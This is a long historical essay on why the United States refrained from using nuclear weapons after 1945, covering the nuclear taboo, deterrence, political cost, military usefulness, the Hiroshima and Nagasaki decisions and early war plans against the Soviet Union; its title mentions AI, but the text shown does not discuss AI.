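# Why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after 1945, and what this suggests about decisive AI

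## The puzzle of American restraint and four explanations for it

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Only the United States had the bomb until August 1949, a period known as the nuclear monopoly, and its arsenal remained far larger than any other for years afterwards. The United States fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam against armies without nuclear weapons. It settled for a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam, but did not use nuclear weapons in either war. Scholars have argued for decades over why. They define "use" as exploding a weapon against an enemy, which excludes tests and the many nuclear threats American governments made.

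Few people who considered the question early on expected nuclear weapons to go unused after 1945. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed services), predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. Lieutenant General James Gavin wrote in 1958 that they would become conventional because they were cheap, effective and easy to handle. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald quotes both forecasts in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005). Her book *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) opens with a quotation from a 1960 address in which the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most.

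### Where deterrence runs out

The usual explanation is deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening a response that would do more harm than the action is worth. Each superpower refrained from attacking because the other would have retaliated. This is hard to fault as an account of how the United States and the Soviet Union behaved towards each other from the late 1950s on, when Soviet forces became able to hit American territory.

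The hard cases to explain are those in which nobody on the other side could retaliate with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) cites the American nuclear monopoly, the years of overwhelming American advantage that followed, Korea, Vietnam, and the 1991 war against Iraq. The book that grew out of this article adds the American war in Afghanistan and the 2003 Iraq war. Britain also did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. In all these cases, a nuclear power refrained from first use, meaning the use of a nuclear weapon against an opponent who has not used one.

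Tannenwald also asks why, if nuclear weapons are so frightening, states without them attacked states that had them. China attacked American forces in Korea, and North Vietnam attacked them in the Vietnam War. Argentina attacked Britain in the Falklands in 1982. Iraq attacked both American forces and Israel in 1991, when the United States and Israel had about 20,000 warheads between them. Tannenwald suggests that the attackers may have counted on the world's disgust at nuclear weapons to protect them.

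That may be true, but the attacks alone don't prove it. China or Iraq could have expected restraint because the stakes seemed too small for a nuclear reply, or because a powerful ally backed them. Except when Iraq attacked Israel, the attackers also targeted forces or possessions far from the nuclear state's homeland, where a nuclear threat is least believable. The attacks do show that several governments with every reason to fear the bomb bet that their enemy would not use it.

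### The size of the American lead

The US government has published its warhead totals. The figures up to 1961 come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and those from 1962 on come from *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), a fact sheet from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads. There is no Soviet equivalent, and Kristensen and Norris note in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (2013) that Russia has released very little about its stockpile. The Soviet column below therefore gives their estimates, as reprinted in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a page from CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

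| Year | American warheads (official) | Their total yield in megatons (official) | Soviet warheads (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 12,825 | 3,322 |
| 1968 | 29,561 | 11,838 | 9,399 |

Some figures in the scholarly literature differ from these numbers in the early years. Tannenwald gives 1,187 bombs for 1953, which is close to the official figure, but her 250 for 1949 is almost 50 percent above the official 170. It is much closer to an older unofficial estimate of 235, which the CNDP table still lists. The official figure is the better one to use. The difference matters somewhat to the argument because a shortage of bombs is one proposed reason for restraint, and a smaller stockpile makes that reason more plausible.

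Warhead counts also overstate Soviet nuclear strength in the early 1950s, since a bomb threatens a country only if something can carry it there. The CIA's draft estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US Through Mid-1955* (1953) identified one Soviet bomber in service that could carry atomic weapons to distant targets, the TU-4, a copy of the American B-29. Without refuelling in the air, the standard version could not reach the United States and return, even from the nearest base area in north-east Siberia. The TU-4 could reach most American targets only on one-way missions with refuelling on the way, and the CIA expected extremely high losses on those.

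But the estimate covered only the continental United States. The same aircraft had a combat radius of 1,700 nautical miles, enough to reach London or Tokyo and return. An American official in 1953 had little reason to fear an attack on American cities, but more reason to fear one on allied cities. So "no fear of retaliation" slightly overstates the case for the Korean War, though it fits the years of the American nuclear monopoly and Iraq well enough.

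### A behaviour and a belief about it

The long record of American non-use cannot show what the people concerned believed, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Similarly, a family that has never eaten horse may think it wrong to do so, or may simply live far from anyone who sells it.

Tannenwald uses "nuclear taboo" to mean the belief about first use, not the non-use itself. A taboo is an especially forceful norm, or shared standard of right and wrong conduct. It protects a society from something the society considers dangerous, and people who hold it tend not to consider the forbidden act at all. Any nuclear explosion in war, however small, would clearly violate the nuclear taboo, and nobody can confidently predict what would follow.

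The belief can even come before the behaviour. In the early 1950s, when non-use had lasted less than a decade and was hardly a tradition, American leaders began to speak of a taboo, which some of them wanted to get rid of.

Tannenwald concedes that the nuclear taboo only loosely resembles ordinary taboos. States may own nuclear weapons and rehearse their use, which is unusual for something taboo. When she wrote in 2005, no treaty banned their use outright. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, now does so for its members, none of which has nuclear weapons. She also grants in the 1999 article that the early norm was not yet a full taboo and that it strengthened over time.

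### The taboo

On this explanation, American leaders held back because first use had come to seem wrong or out of bounds, to them or to people whose views they had to consider. It was an old moral idea that war should spare those who are not fighting and should not destroy out of all proportion to its aims. The new view extended that judgment to a whole class of weapon, so that even a small nuclear bomb dropped on troops in a desert would be objectionable. It prevailed over the traditional military view that weapons are neutral and only their use matters, under which such a bomb would raise no special problem.

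Tannenwald separates three effects of the taboo:

- **Regulative effects** restrain something people would otherwise do. The main one is the injunction against using nuclear weapons first.
- **Constitutive effects** shape the categories in which people think. The taboo helped to create a class of unacceptable "weapons of mass destruction", set against "conventional" weapons that seem ordinary by comparison. It also became part of what it means to be a civilized state. She cites a phrase from the 1991 war, "only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons".
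- **Permissive effects** are side effects. By drawing all the disapproval to one kind of weapon, the taboo can shelter the others. American aircraft dropped conventional bombs on Vietnam with the combined force of dozens of Hiroshimas, and an official who had ruled out nuclear weapons might feel that the rest needed less defending.

She argues that no account of the whole pattern of non-use works without the taboo, though she does not say that it is the only cause or even that it explains most of non-use. Realists, who explain what states do by power and material interest, reply that norms merely reflect the interests of the strong, and that a supposed taboo is hard to tell apart from ordinary prudence.

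Tannenwald's best answer to the realists is that the taboo came largely from a grassroots anti-nuclear movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb. The American government resisted them because it wanted to stay free to use its main weapon. It should not have resisted so much if the norm merely served American interests. This argument works well for the 1950s but less well after the 1960s, by which time the Soviet Union could strike back and a general rule against first use had begun to suit the United States quite well.

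### The political cost

Leaders may also hold back because they fear that allies would leave, neutral countries would turn hostile, or voters would punish the president. This explanation can hold even if the leaders themselves have no moral objection to using nuclear weapons.

The political scientist T. V. Paul offers a version of this explanation based on reputation in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). Paul prefers "tradition" to "taboo". A tradition of non-use is a habit of restraint that states maintain mainly because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a precedent for others. It constrains leaders less than a taboo would, because a leader who thinks the stakes are high enough can decide to accept those consequences.

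The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling supplied much of the reasoning behind the idea of a precedent. He used the term "focal point" for a solution that rivals can settle on without negotiating because it stands out from the others. "No nuclear weapons" stands out in a way that "only small ones" does not, because people can argue forever about what counts as small. Once a state crosses the line, there is no equally obvious place to stop. Even if the physical difference between a very small nuclear weapon and a very large ordinary bomb is slight, the distinction is real, as Tannenwald reports the argument, because people believe it is.

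Schelling belongs only partly to the self-interested camp, however, because he also attributed the special status of nuclear weapons to plain revulsion. He thought the growth of that status was "as important as the development of nuclear arsenals". Tannenwald adds that people had to create the focal point, because the technology does not supply one. Some had to draw the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and others had to defend it each time engineers produced a smaller warhead.

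Public opinion is the hardest factor to classify, because it can support either a moral or a self-interested explanation of restraint. An adviser who tells the president that the British would never forgive a nuclear strike may be passing on a moral judgment that he shares, or he may think the British sentimental and be worried about the air bases the United States would lose. Tannenwald calls the second kind of restraint instrumental, and contrasts it with substantive restraint, where officials hold back because they themselves think the act wrong. She counts both as effects of the taboo, whereas a realist would attribute the concern about air bases to national interest alone.

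Each side has a point. The political cost exists only because people in Britain object, and if they object on moral grounds, the taboo is restraining the president indirectly. But this president would still go ahead if he could do it secretly, while one who held the taboo himself would refuse. The British might also object because they live within range of Soviet bombers, in which case the political cost comes from an ally's fear of retaliation. It therefore seems best to classify a speaker's own moral refusal as taboo and a speaker's worry about other people's reactions as political cost, and to ask each time why those other people objected.

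### Fear of retaliation

Deterrence can also explain American restraint toward opponents without nuclear weapons, since such an opponent may have a nuclear-armed patron. The Soviet Union backed North Korea and North Vietnam, and it backed China in the early 1950s.

Fear of the patron's response can deter a nuclear strike even if the patron would not answer with a nuclear weapon. In the scenario that worried American officials over Vietnam, nuclear strikes would bring the Chinese army into the war, beating that army would take more nuclear strikes, and the Soviet Union would then come in. Tannenwald notes that most of them thought Soviet entry unlikely. But a small chance of a world war can outweigh a fairly large chance of a local victory, so fear of escalation could still explain their restraint.

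The retaliation explanation fits the timing poorly. If fear of retaliation were the main reason for American restraint, that restraint should have strengthened as the Soviet numbers in the table grew. It should have been weakest before 1949, still fairly weak in 1953, and weak again in 1991 against Iraq, which had no patron prepared to fight for it.

### Military usefulness

The simplest explanation is that nuclear weapons would not have been militarily effective. The United States might have had too few bombs, or too few aircraft and trained crews to deliver them. There might have been no suitable target, or ordinary bombs might have worked as well. Commanders might also have feared that using a bomb without deciding the battle would make the arsenal look less frightening to adversaries elsewhere.

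Some of these reasons weakened over time. The United States had to be sparing with its bombs when it had 170 and faced a possible war in Europe, but not when it had 25,000. It also acquired tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against troops, bases or supply lines in a battle area and usually have a lower yield, so the lack of a suitable weapon became a weaker reason for restraint. Other reasons persisted, particularly the availability of good conventional alternatives.

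Tannenwald objects that the usefulness of nuclear weapons depends partly on attitudes toward them. A military that regards them as a last resort will put its money and training into the alternatives, and will then find, correctly, that the alternatives suffice. In the Korean War, officers who favoured nuclear use tended to see good targets, while those who opposed it tended to see none. This gives her argument some support, but an officer might well have opposed using the bomb because he had looked for targets and found none.

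### What the minutes of a meeting should contain

Records of private meetings are the best evidence for judging these explanations, since officials have less reason to pose in private than in public. Tannenwald sets out what such records should contain if the taboo or one of its materialist rivals explains the restraint. The middle column below adapts her criteria to the four explanations, and the last column adds what should loosen the restraint if each explanation is right.

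| Explanation | What officials should be saying | What should loosen the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Use is simply wrong, or "we don't do things like this". People refuse to discuss it, and whoever raises it has to justify doing so. | Very little, short of a threat to the country's survival. Secrecy and good targets should make no difference. |
| Political cost | Allies, Asian governments or voters would turn against us. We would set a precedent. Speakers may resent the obstacle. | Secrecy, a public that approves, or allies who agree. |
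| Fear of retaliation | Estimates of what Moscow or Beijing would do, and of how exposed American cities, bases and allies are. | A weak rival, or a patron unlikely to step in. |
| Military usefulness | Numbers of bombs, targets, delivery, likely effects, and comparison with conventional weapons. | A better target, a larger stockpile, or a battle that conventional forces are about to lose. |

A single memorandum can contain all four kinds of reason, so it helps to look at which reason officials treated as decisive and which side had to make its case. Tannenwald pays close attention to this burden of proof. In 1945 it fell on the few who doubted that the United States should use the bomb. If officials twenty years later had to defend even considering a nuclear option, the number of targets alone cannot explain the change.

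Records that don't mention nuclear weapons are harder to interpret. On Tannenwald's account, a taboo at its strongest becomes an assumption that nobody bothers to state, so nuclear weapons would not appear in the minutes, but they would also be absent if the staff had never seen a use for them. The most informative records are therefore from meetings where somebody did raise the subject, because the replies can show whether the others thought the bomb would not work or thought it should not have been brought up at all.

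## 1945: the only holder of the bomb uses it twice

Harry Truman had been president for thirteen days when he got his first full briefing on the atomic bomb. Franklin Roosevelt had died on 12 April 1945 without telling him about the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the bomb. On 25 April Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, took Truman through a 23-page memorandum in no more than 45 minutes. Groves remembered Truman interrupting to complain that he did not like to read papers. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time.

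The plans were already well advanced. Groves had written that the first bomb should be ready about 1 August and that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Historians still disagree over whether Truman made a real decision to use it. Burr (2005) sets out their positions alongside the declassified documents in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made a real choice between kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would and should use the bomb. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans".

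### Targets and orders

In the spring of 1945 Groves set up a Target Committee of officers and scientists, who wanted a large urban area more than three miles across. They advised against attacking an isolated military site, as Wellerstein (2018) notes in *A “purely military” target?*. They wanted any small military objective to lie inside a much larger area exposed to the blast, so that a badly aimed bomb would not be wasted.

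Stimson chaired a second body, the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy. On 31 May its members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". They also favoured attacking without warning. Bernstein reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since families would be in the houses.

The Target Committee's first choice was Kyoto, the former capital. Stimson took it off the list and kept it off, although Groves tried repeatedly to put it back. Historians still argue about Stimson's motives, but in his diary for 24 July he gave a strategic reason, that destroying Kyoto might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Russians after the war. Truman emphatically agreed, which was his only real contribution to the choice of targets.

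The order to use the bomb came from Truman's subordinates. Air force commanders apparently did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city, so they asked General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, for written authority. Groves drafted the order, Marshall and Stimson approved it, and General Thomas Handy signed it on 25 July. It listed Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as possible targets for the first bomb and directed the air force to drop more "as soon as made ready", so nobody had to go back to the president before dropping the second.

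### Why the objectors had to make the case

Before Hiroshima, American bombers were burning down Japanese cities one after another, and the historian John Dower estimates that air raids had killed about 183,000 civilians. The atomic planners had to ask the air force to spare a few cities so that the bomb would have intact targets. The bomb must have looked to most officials like a faster way of doing what the air force did every week. Anyone who opposed it because it would kill civilians would have had to oppose the whole air campaign.

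On 1 June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson complained to General Henry Arnold, who commanded the air forces, about the bombing of Tokyo. Arnold replied that Japanese industry was scattered in small workshops among the workers' homes, so bombers could not destroy the workshops without destroying the homes. Five days later Stimson told Truman that he did not want the United States to get "the reputation of outdoing Hitler in atrocities". He said he also feared that the air force would bomb Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon could not show its strength. Truman laughed and said he understood.

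The best-known objection from scientists was the Franck report of June 1945, which the physicist James Franck and colleagues wrote at the project's Chicago laboratory. They opposed a surprise attack and proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island. Their main concern was the nuclear arms race they expected after the war. They thought that only international control could prevent it, and that such control would be hard to negotiate if the United States had used the bomb first. But on 16 June a panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, head of the Los Alamos laboratory, advised Stimson to use the bomb against Japan soon.

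Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy, asked on 27 June for a preliminary warning to Japan, so that the United States could keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". On 17 July the physicist Leo Szilard gathered about 68 signatures on a petition that warned of an arms race and asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms, but did not rule out military use. Truman was already in Europe and never saw the petition.

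Most of these objections concerned political consequences. Franck and Szilard feared an arms race, and Bard worried about the country's good name. So did Marshall, who warned on 29 May of the "opprobrium" that an ill-considered attack might bring. He is the only senior official with recorded doubts before Hiroshima about using the bomb on cities, according to History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings*. Moral unease probably lay behind some of the objections, but none of these officials treated atomic bombs as a forbidden class of weapon. The Interim Committee considered the objections and reaffirmed its advice.

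### Two attacks and a halt

A B-29 dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. On 9 August another crew set out to drop a plutonium bomb on Kokura, but they could not attack the city and bombed their alternate target, Nagasaki.

In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, Wellerstein (2020) traces most published death tolls to one of two efforts, whose totals differ by a factor of almost two. American government teams in the 1940s estimated about 70,000 dead in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki, or about 110,000 in total. Japanese and international scientists reworked the figures in the 1970s and arrived at about 140,000 and 70,000, or about 210,000 in total. Both totals cover deaths within several months of the attacks.

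The two groups differed mainly over how many people were in the cities when the bombs fell. Investigators could work out the death rate at each distance from the explosion, partly because schools had kept good records of their pupils' fates. But calculating the death toll also required population figures, and the official ones missed Korean forced labourers, commuters and others, whom the later study tried to include. Stafford Warren, who led the Manhattan Project's count, told Congress that he could offer nothing "more than a guess". Wellerstein sees no sound basis for averaging the two groups' estimates. At Hiroshima, soldiers and sailors made up less than a tenth of the casualties.

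On 10 August Groves told Marshall in a report that the next plutonium bomb was ahead of schedule and that the air force could drop it within about a week. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the report that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids".

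Truman had reserved the decision to himself but had not renounced the bomb. On 13 August, the day before Japan surrendered, two officers were still discussing by telephone how to use further bombs to support an invasion. It is one of the earliest known conversations about what later became tactical nuclear weapons.

Few Americans shared the president's distress. In a Gallup poll of 26 August, 85 percent approved of the bombings, and only 1.7 percent of 595 newspaper editorials that year opposed them, according to American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* But in 1946 the Federal Council of Churches declared itself "deeply penitent" for what it called an irresponsible use of the bomb, according to Skeptic magazine. Such criticism troubled Stimson enough that he published a defence in 1947, calling the bombing "our least abhorrent choice".

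### What the bombing was for

Stimson defended the use of the bomb by arguing that it ended the war quickly and spared American soldiers an invasion due to begin on 1 November, and this became the standard account. Historians who broadly accept it, such as Richard Frank and Robert Maddox, rely heavily on Japanese diplomatic cables that American codebreakers read at the time. In mid-July Foreign Minister Togo was asking the Soviet Union to mediate, but he rejected anything like unconditional surrender. Other intercepts revealed a large build-up of troops on Kyushu, where the Americans planned to land.

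The standard account is weakest on the number of lives saved. Defenders of the bombing later said an invasion would have caused several hundred thousand to a million American casualties, and historians have long argued over how inflated these figures were. In June 1945 one of the Army's chief planners had derided an estimate of 500,000. But Truman could have wanted to avoid an invasion even if he expected fewer casualties than that.

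Alperovitz put forward the main rival account in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965). Frank writes in *Review of Hiroshima in History* (2007) that the book upended the earlier consensus. Alperovitz argues that American leaders knew Japan would probably surrender once the Soviet Union declared war and the Allies let the emperor stay, and that they used the bomb largely to impress Moscow. Some of his evidence is striking. In May 1945 Stimson compared the bomb to a "royal straight flush" in dealing with the Soviets. That same month Truman told a former ambassador that he wanted to put off meeting Stalin until after the first test.

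These remarks show that American leaders expected the bomb to help them against Stalin, but not that they would have left it unused if Stalin had not been a concern. It seems more likely that, as Bernstein argues, Truman mainly wanted to end the war and intimidating the Soviet Union was a "bonus". Historians also disagree about whether the bomb ended the war. Frank calls the Soviet attack on Japanese forces "significant but not decisive", whereas Tsuyoshi Hasegawa thinks it did more than the two bombs to bring about the surrender.

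Bernstein himself attributes the bombings to momentum. Thousands of people had worked to produce a weapon for use in the war, everyone in charge assumed they would use it, and no one saw a reason to stop. *Learning from Truman's Decision* quotes his doubt that any major power in the Second World War would have held back, which would make the United States and Truman typical.

Dower's *War Without Mercy* (1986) and Ronald Takaki's *Hiroshima* (1995) stress racial hatred of the Japanese. Truman called the Japanese "savages, ruthless, merciless and fanatic" in his journal and beasts in a letter of 9 August, but in both places he added that this did not excuse Americans for behaving the same way. The obvious test of this explanation is whether the United States would have dropped the bomb on a German city, which nobody can know because Germany surrendered in May, before any bomb was ready. Hatred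 may better explain why so few Americans objected to the firebombing than why the government dropped the atomic bomb.

Several of these motives could have operated together. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* notes that Wellerstein accepts that each played some part. Wellerstein himself asks whether Truman understood what he was letting happen.

### What Truman thought he had agreed to

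Wellerstein argues that Truman mistook the choice between Kyoto and Hiroshima for a choice between a city and a military base. Stimson, arguing to spare Kyoto, had contrasted its civilian character with Hiroshima's military importance. On 25 July, the day after he and Stimson last discussed it, Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that the bomb was meant for soldiers and sailors, not for women and children.

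Wellerstein found the same language in drafts of the radio address that Truman gave on 9 August. The second draft, written after the Hiroshima attack, calls the city "purely a military base" and says the government had not wanted to kill women and children. On the morning of 8 August Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the damage, and newspapers began to report enormous casualties. The version Truman delivered dropped "purely" and said only that the United States had wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible". Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, provides some independent support. According to the historian Peter Kuznick, Leahy complained in 1949 that Truman had told him they would hit only military objectives.

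Wellerstein thinks that Truman had no forewarning of Nagasaki, and that the attack was already under way when he learned what Hiroshima was. The argument rests on a telegram that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July, which gave about 6 August for the first bomb "of tested type" and about 24 August for the second. The tested type was the plutonium bomb. The telegram did not mention the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb. A reader who missed the distinction would have expected one attack and then a pause of more than two weeks.

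Reviewers have mostly been impressed. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder, a former CIA official, finds the Kyoto argument strong. A less favorable review on USSO, a British site for American studies, cites an earlier version of the argument as an example of "imaginative leaps". Bernstein and Frank had long ago suggested that the journal entry meant either that Truman failed to grasp the power of the weapon or that he was deceiving himself about the targets. Wellerstein concedes that his interpretation is not conclusive.

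The drafts also fit Wellerstein's timeline less neatly than he suggests. The fifth draft still contains the phrase "purely a military base", and the speechwriters finished it after receiving a letter dated 8 August, so presumably after Truman had seen the photograph. On the evening of 9 August, Truman still told the country that Hiroshima was "a military base", although on Wellerstein's own account he knew better by then. Whatever Truman believed in July, that broadcast was misleading, which makes self-deception or plain public relations harder to dismiss as an explanation.

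The Nagasaki claim is easier to accept, at least about timing. Truman knew more bombs were coming, but the order let the military choose the dates, and no known document shows that anyone told him the second would be dropped within three days of the first.

### What the case implies about later restraint

The bombings of August 1945 fit all four explanations of American restraint, so they do little to show which are right. Japan could not retaliate in kind and had no nuclear-armed patron. The bomb seemed useful, political objections looked manageable, and no nuclear taboo existed yet. However, the bombings count against the idea that a democracy's character would stop it from using the bomb when it had a monopoly. Secrecy kept Congress and the voters out of the decision, but most voters approved when they heard about it.

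Truman's halt to the atomic bombing on 10 August is more revealing. He gave a moral reason in private, when the public supported him and Japan had no bomb, so the halt is hard to explain by fear of political backlash or retaliation. But Japan had offered to surrender that day, so he gave up little by stopping. He may also have wanted to regain control of an operation that was proceeding without his involvement.

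Truman's later private remarks make the moral reason more credible. In December 1945 he drafted a speech that described the bomb as a means of "the wholesale slaughter of human beings". In 1948, when he refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, he told their leaders that "this isn't a military weapon", as Wellerstein recounts in *What You May Not Know About Truman*. This is substantive restraint, and it favours the taboo explanation over the other three. However, evidence about one man cannot establish that others shared his belief, as a taboo requires.

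Wellerstein goes further, arguing that Truman's misunderstanding and the horror that followed are the major reason nobody has used the bomb since. Ross admires the book but wishes it had traced that influence through later administrations. Truman's revulsion could affect their decisions only through what he left behind, mainly the rule that the president alone may order nuclear use and a precedent of not giving the order.

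## 1945 to 1961: why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was ahead

One possible reason the United States never used the bomb on the Soviet Union is that Truman was horrified by what it did to Japanese cities. Another is that, for most of the time that only the United States had the bomb, it probably could not have won a war against the Soviet Union with it.

### What the monopoly amounted to

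Within weeks of Japan's surrender, planners in the Army Air Forces worked out how many atomic bombs they would need to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to fight. In a study kept in the Manhattan Project file *Stockpile, Storage, and Military Characteristics* (Manhattan Engineer District, 1945), they listed 66 cities and assumed that losses and poor aim would waste about half the bombs. They asked for at least 123, and ideally 466. Groves thought these figures excessive, because a bomber did not have to flatten a whole city to put it out of action. The planners also noted that the country had no approved programme for producing bombs.

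By the official count, the United States had 9 bombs at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. The stockpile passed the planners' minimum in 1949 and their ideal figure in 1952.

These bombs were slow to prepare, and few aircraft could carry them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bombs in 1947, stored them in pieces, and the historian David Rosenberg found that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. The finished bomb weighed around 10,000 pounds, so only the largest aircraft could lift it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, counts 22 suitable B-29s in 1947 in the Strategic Air Command, the force that would have made the attack. The B-29s that Truman sent to Britain during the Berlin crisis of 1948 were ordinary ones that could not carry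 atomic bombs.

The crews would also have had trouble finding their targets. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union and few recent photographs of it, so the Air Force relied heavily on interviews with former soldiers who had fought there. The crews' target folders were out of date and often wrong. A 1947 war plan called Broiler assigned 34 bombs to 24 cities, including seven bombs to Moscow. Battle notes that some crews would have had to fly one-way missions, and that the planners counted on at least 100 bombs when the AEC had barely 50.

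American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun most of Western Europe in a war, whatever American bombers did. They credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions and its East European allies with 75 more, against fewer than 20 on the Western side. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later showed that many of the Soviet divisions were far below strength, but the planners believed the number at the time.

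### Seventy cities and no surrender

In October 1948 James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to a committee of officers from all the services, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The committee, which reported in May 1949, examined Trojan, a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with 133 atomic bombs in about 30 days. The United States had fewer than half that many bombs when Forrestal asked.

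The committee was told to assume that every bomb would reach its target area. On that generous assumption, Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that, of the 28 million people in the 70 cities, the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million. The Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40 percent of its industrial capacity, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run short.

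The committee thought the attack would not by itself make the Soviet government give in. It also would not seriously slow the first Soviet advances into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, because the army could fight with the supplies it already had. The committee expected the bombing to confirm what most Soviet citizens had heard from their government about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight.

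Harmon and his fellow officers called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to Soviet war industry, said the advantages of using it early would be "transcending", and wanted the United States to be able to deliver as many bombs as possible. They did not intend their findings as a case for restraint. They warned that atomic bombing would invite retaliation with every weapon of mass destruction the Soviets had. The Joint Chiefs replied in July that the Soviets would use whatever they had in any case, and that all warfare involves destruction. The officers considered the millions of deaths only when estimating the military effect of the bombing, and neither they nor the chiefs questioned whether the killing would be right.

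Trojan was a plan for a war started by the Soviet Union, but its figures also applied to one started by the United States. They implied a long war fought in Western Europe.

### Did reluctance keep the arsenal small?

Military weakness explains restraint less well if the weakness was itself a choice. A president who disliked nuclear weapons might have built few of them, kept them away from the generals, and as a result had none he could use.

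Truman certainly kept atomic bombs out of military custody. On 21 July 1948, with Berlin under Soviet blockade, Forrestal formally asked him to give the armed forces custody of the stockpile. Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the meeting from the diary of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that troops needed to handle a weapon before they fought with it. He also wanted to disperse the bombs so that bombers could use them promptly once the president approved. Lilienthal replied that the issue was civilian control over a weapon unlike any other, and that Truman had thought about it more than anyone alive.

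The service secretaries then hurt their own case for taking custody of the bombs from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Stuart Symington, Secretary of the Air Force, compared the bomb to a product that a company improves after its salesmen hear customers' complaints. Truman answered that the bomb was not a military weapon. Kenneth Royall, Secretary of the Army, complained that 98 percent of the atomic money went to weapons, which made no sense "if we aren't going to use them". Two days later Truman told his cabinet that the AEC would keep the bombs.

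Wellerstein interprets Truman's refusal as a sign that he did not intend to use the bomb again. Truman did tell the AEC's commissioners that he never wanted to order its use again. In September, however, he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision, but that nobody should doubt he would make it if necessary. He may have been telling each audience what it wanted to hear. Together, the remarks suggest that he hated the idea of using the bomb again but had not ruled it out.

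Official policy also left the matter open. In May, Royall had asked for a firm decision on whether the United States would use atomic weapons in a war, because he had heard people question their use on moral grounds. The National Security Council, the president's senior advisory body on foreign and military policy, responded with a paper, NSC 30, which Truman tacitly approved in September. Under NSC 30, the armed forces would plan to use the bomb, but only the president would decide whether to use it, and nobody would seek that decision in advance.

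The drafters wanted to avoid even discussing the question. They feared that a debate might put a moral issue before the American people too early. Moscow might also hear of it, and the slightest doubt about American willingness to use the bomb could provoke a Soviet attack. They added that "every sound citizen in Western Europe" would condemn the United States if it renounced the bomb. So in 1948 officials thought the main political risk was in promising not to use it. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, George Allen (1948) warned that the American public might even force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because people would not accept American casualties that a shorter war could have avoided.

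Reluctance may also have limited the number of bombs, but this is harder to establish. Truman did not learn how small the stockpile was until Lilienthal told him in April 1947, and a president who meant to use it would presumably have asked sooner. Because of secrecy, the war planners did not know the numbers until late that year. Truman also capped the 1950 military budget at about $15 billion, although the services had asked for $29 billion, partly because he feared that rearming would provoke the Soviets.

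But reluctance to use the bomb explains who held the weapons much better than it explains how many there were. Much of the early shortage had practical causes. Scientists had left the weapons laboratory after the war, and in 1946 engineers shut down one of the three plutonium reactors to keep it from wearing out. The tight budget squeezed every service, but if anything it made the bomb more attractive as a cheap substitute for divisions. When better designs became available in the spring of 1948, Truman approved the tests. The stockpile grew from 13 bombs to 170 over the next two years, although Truman said he never wanted to use one. "Until we are sure about peace," he told the commissioners, "there's nothing else to do."

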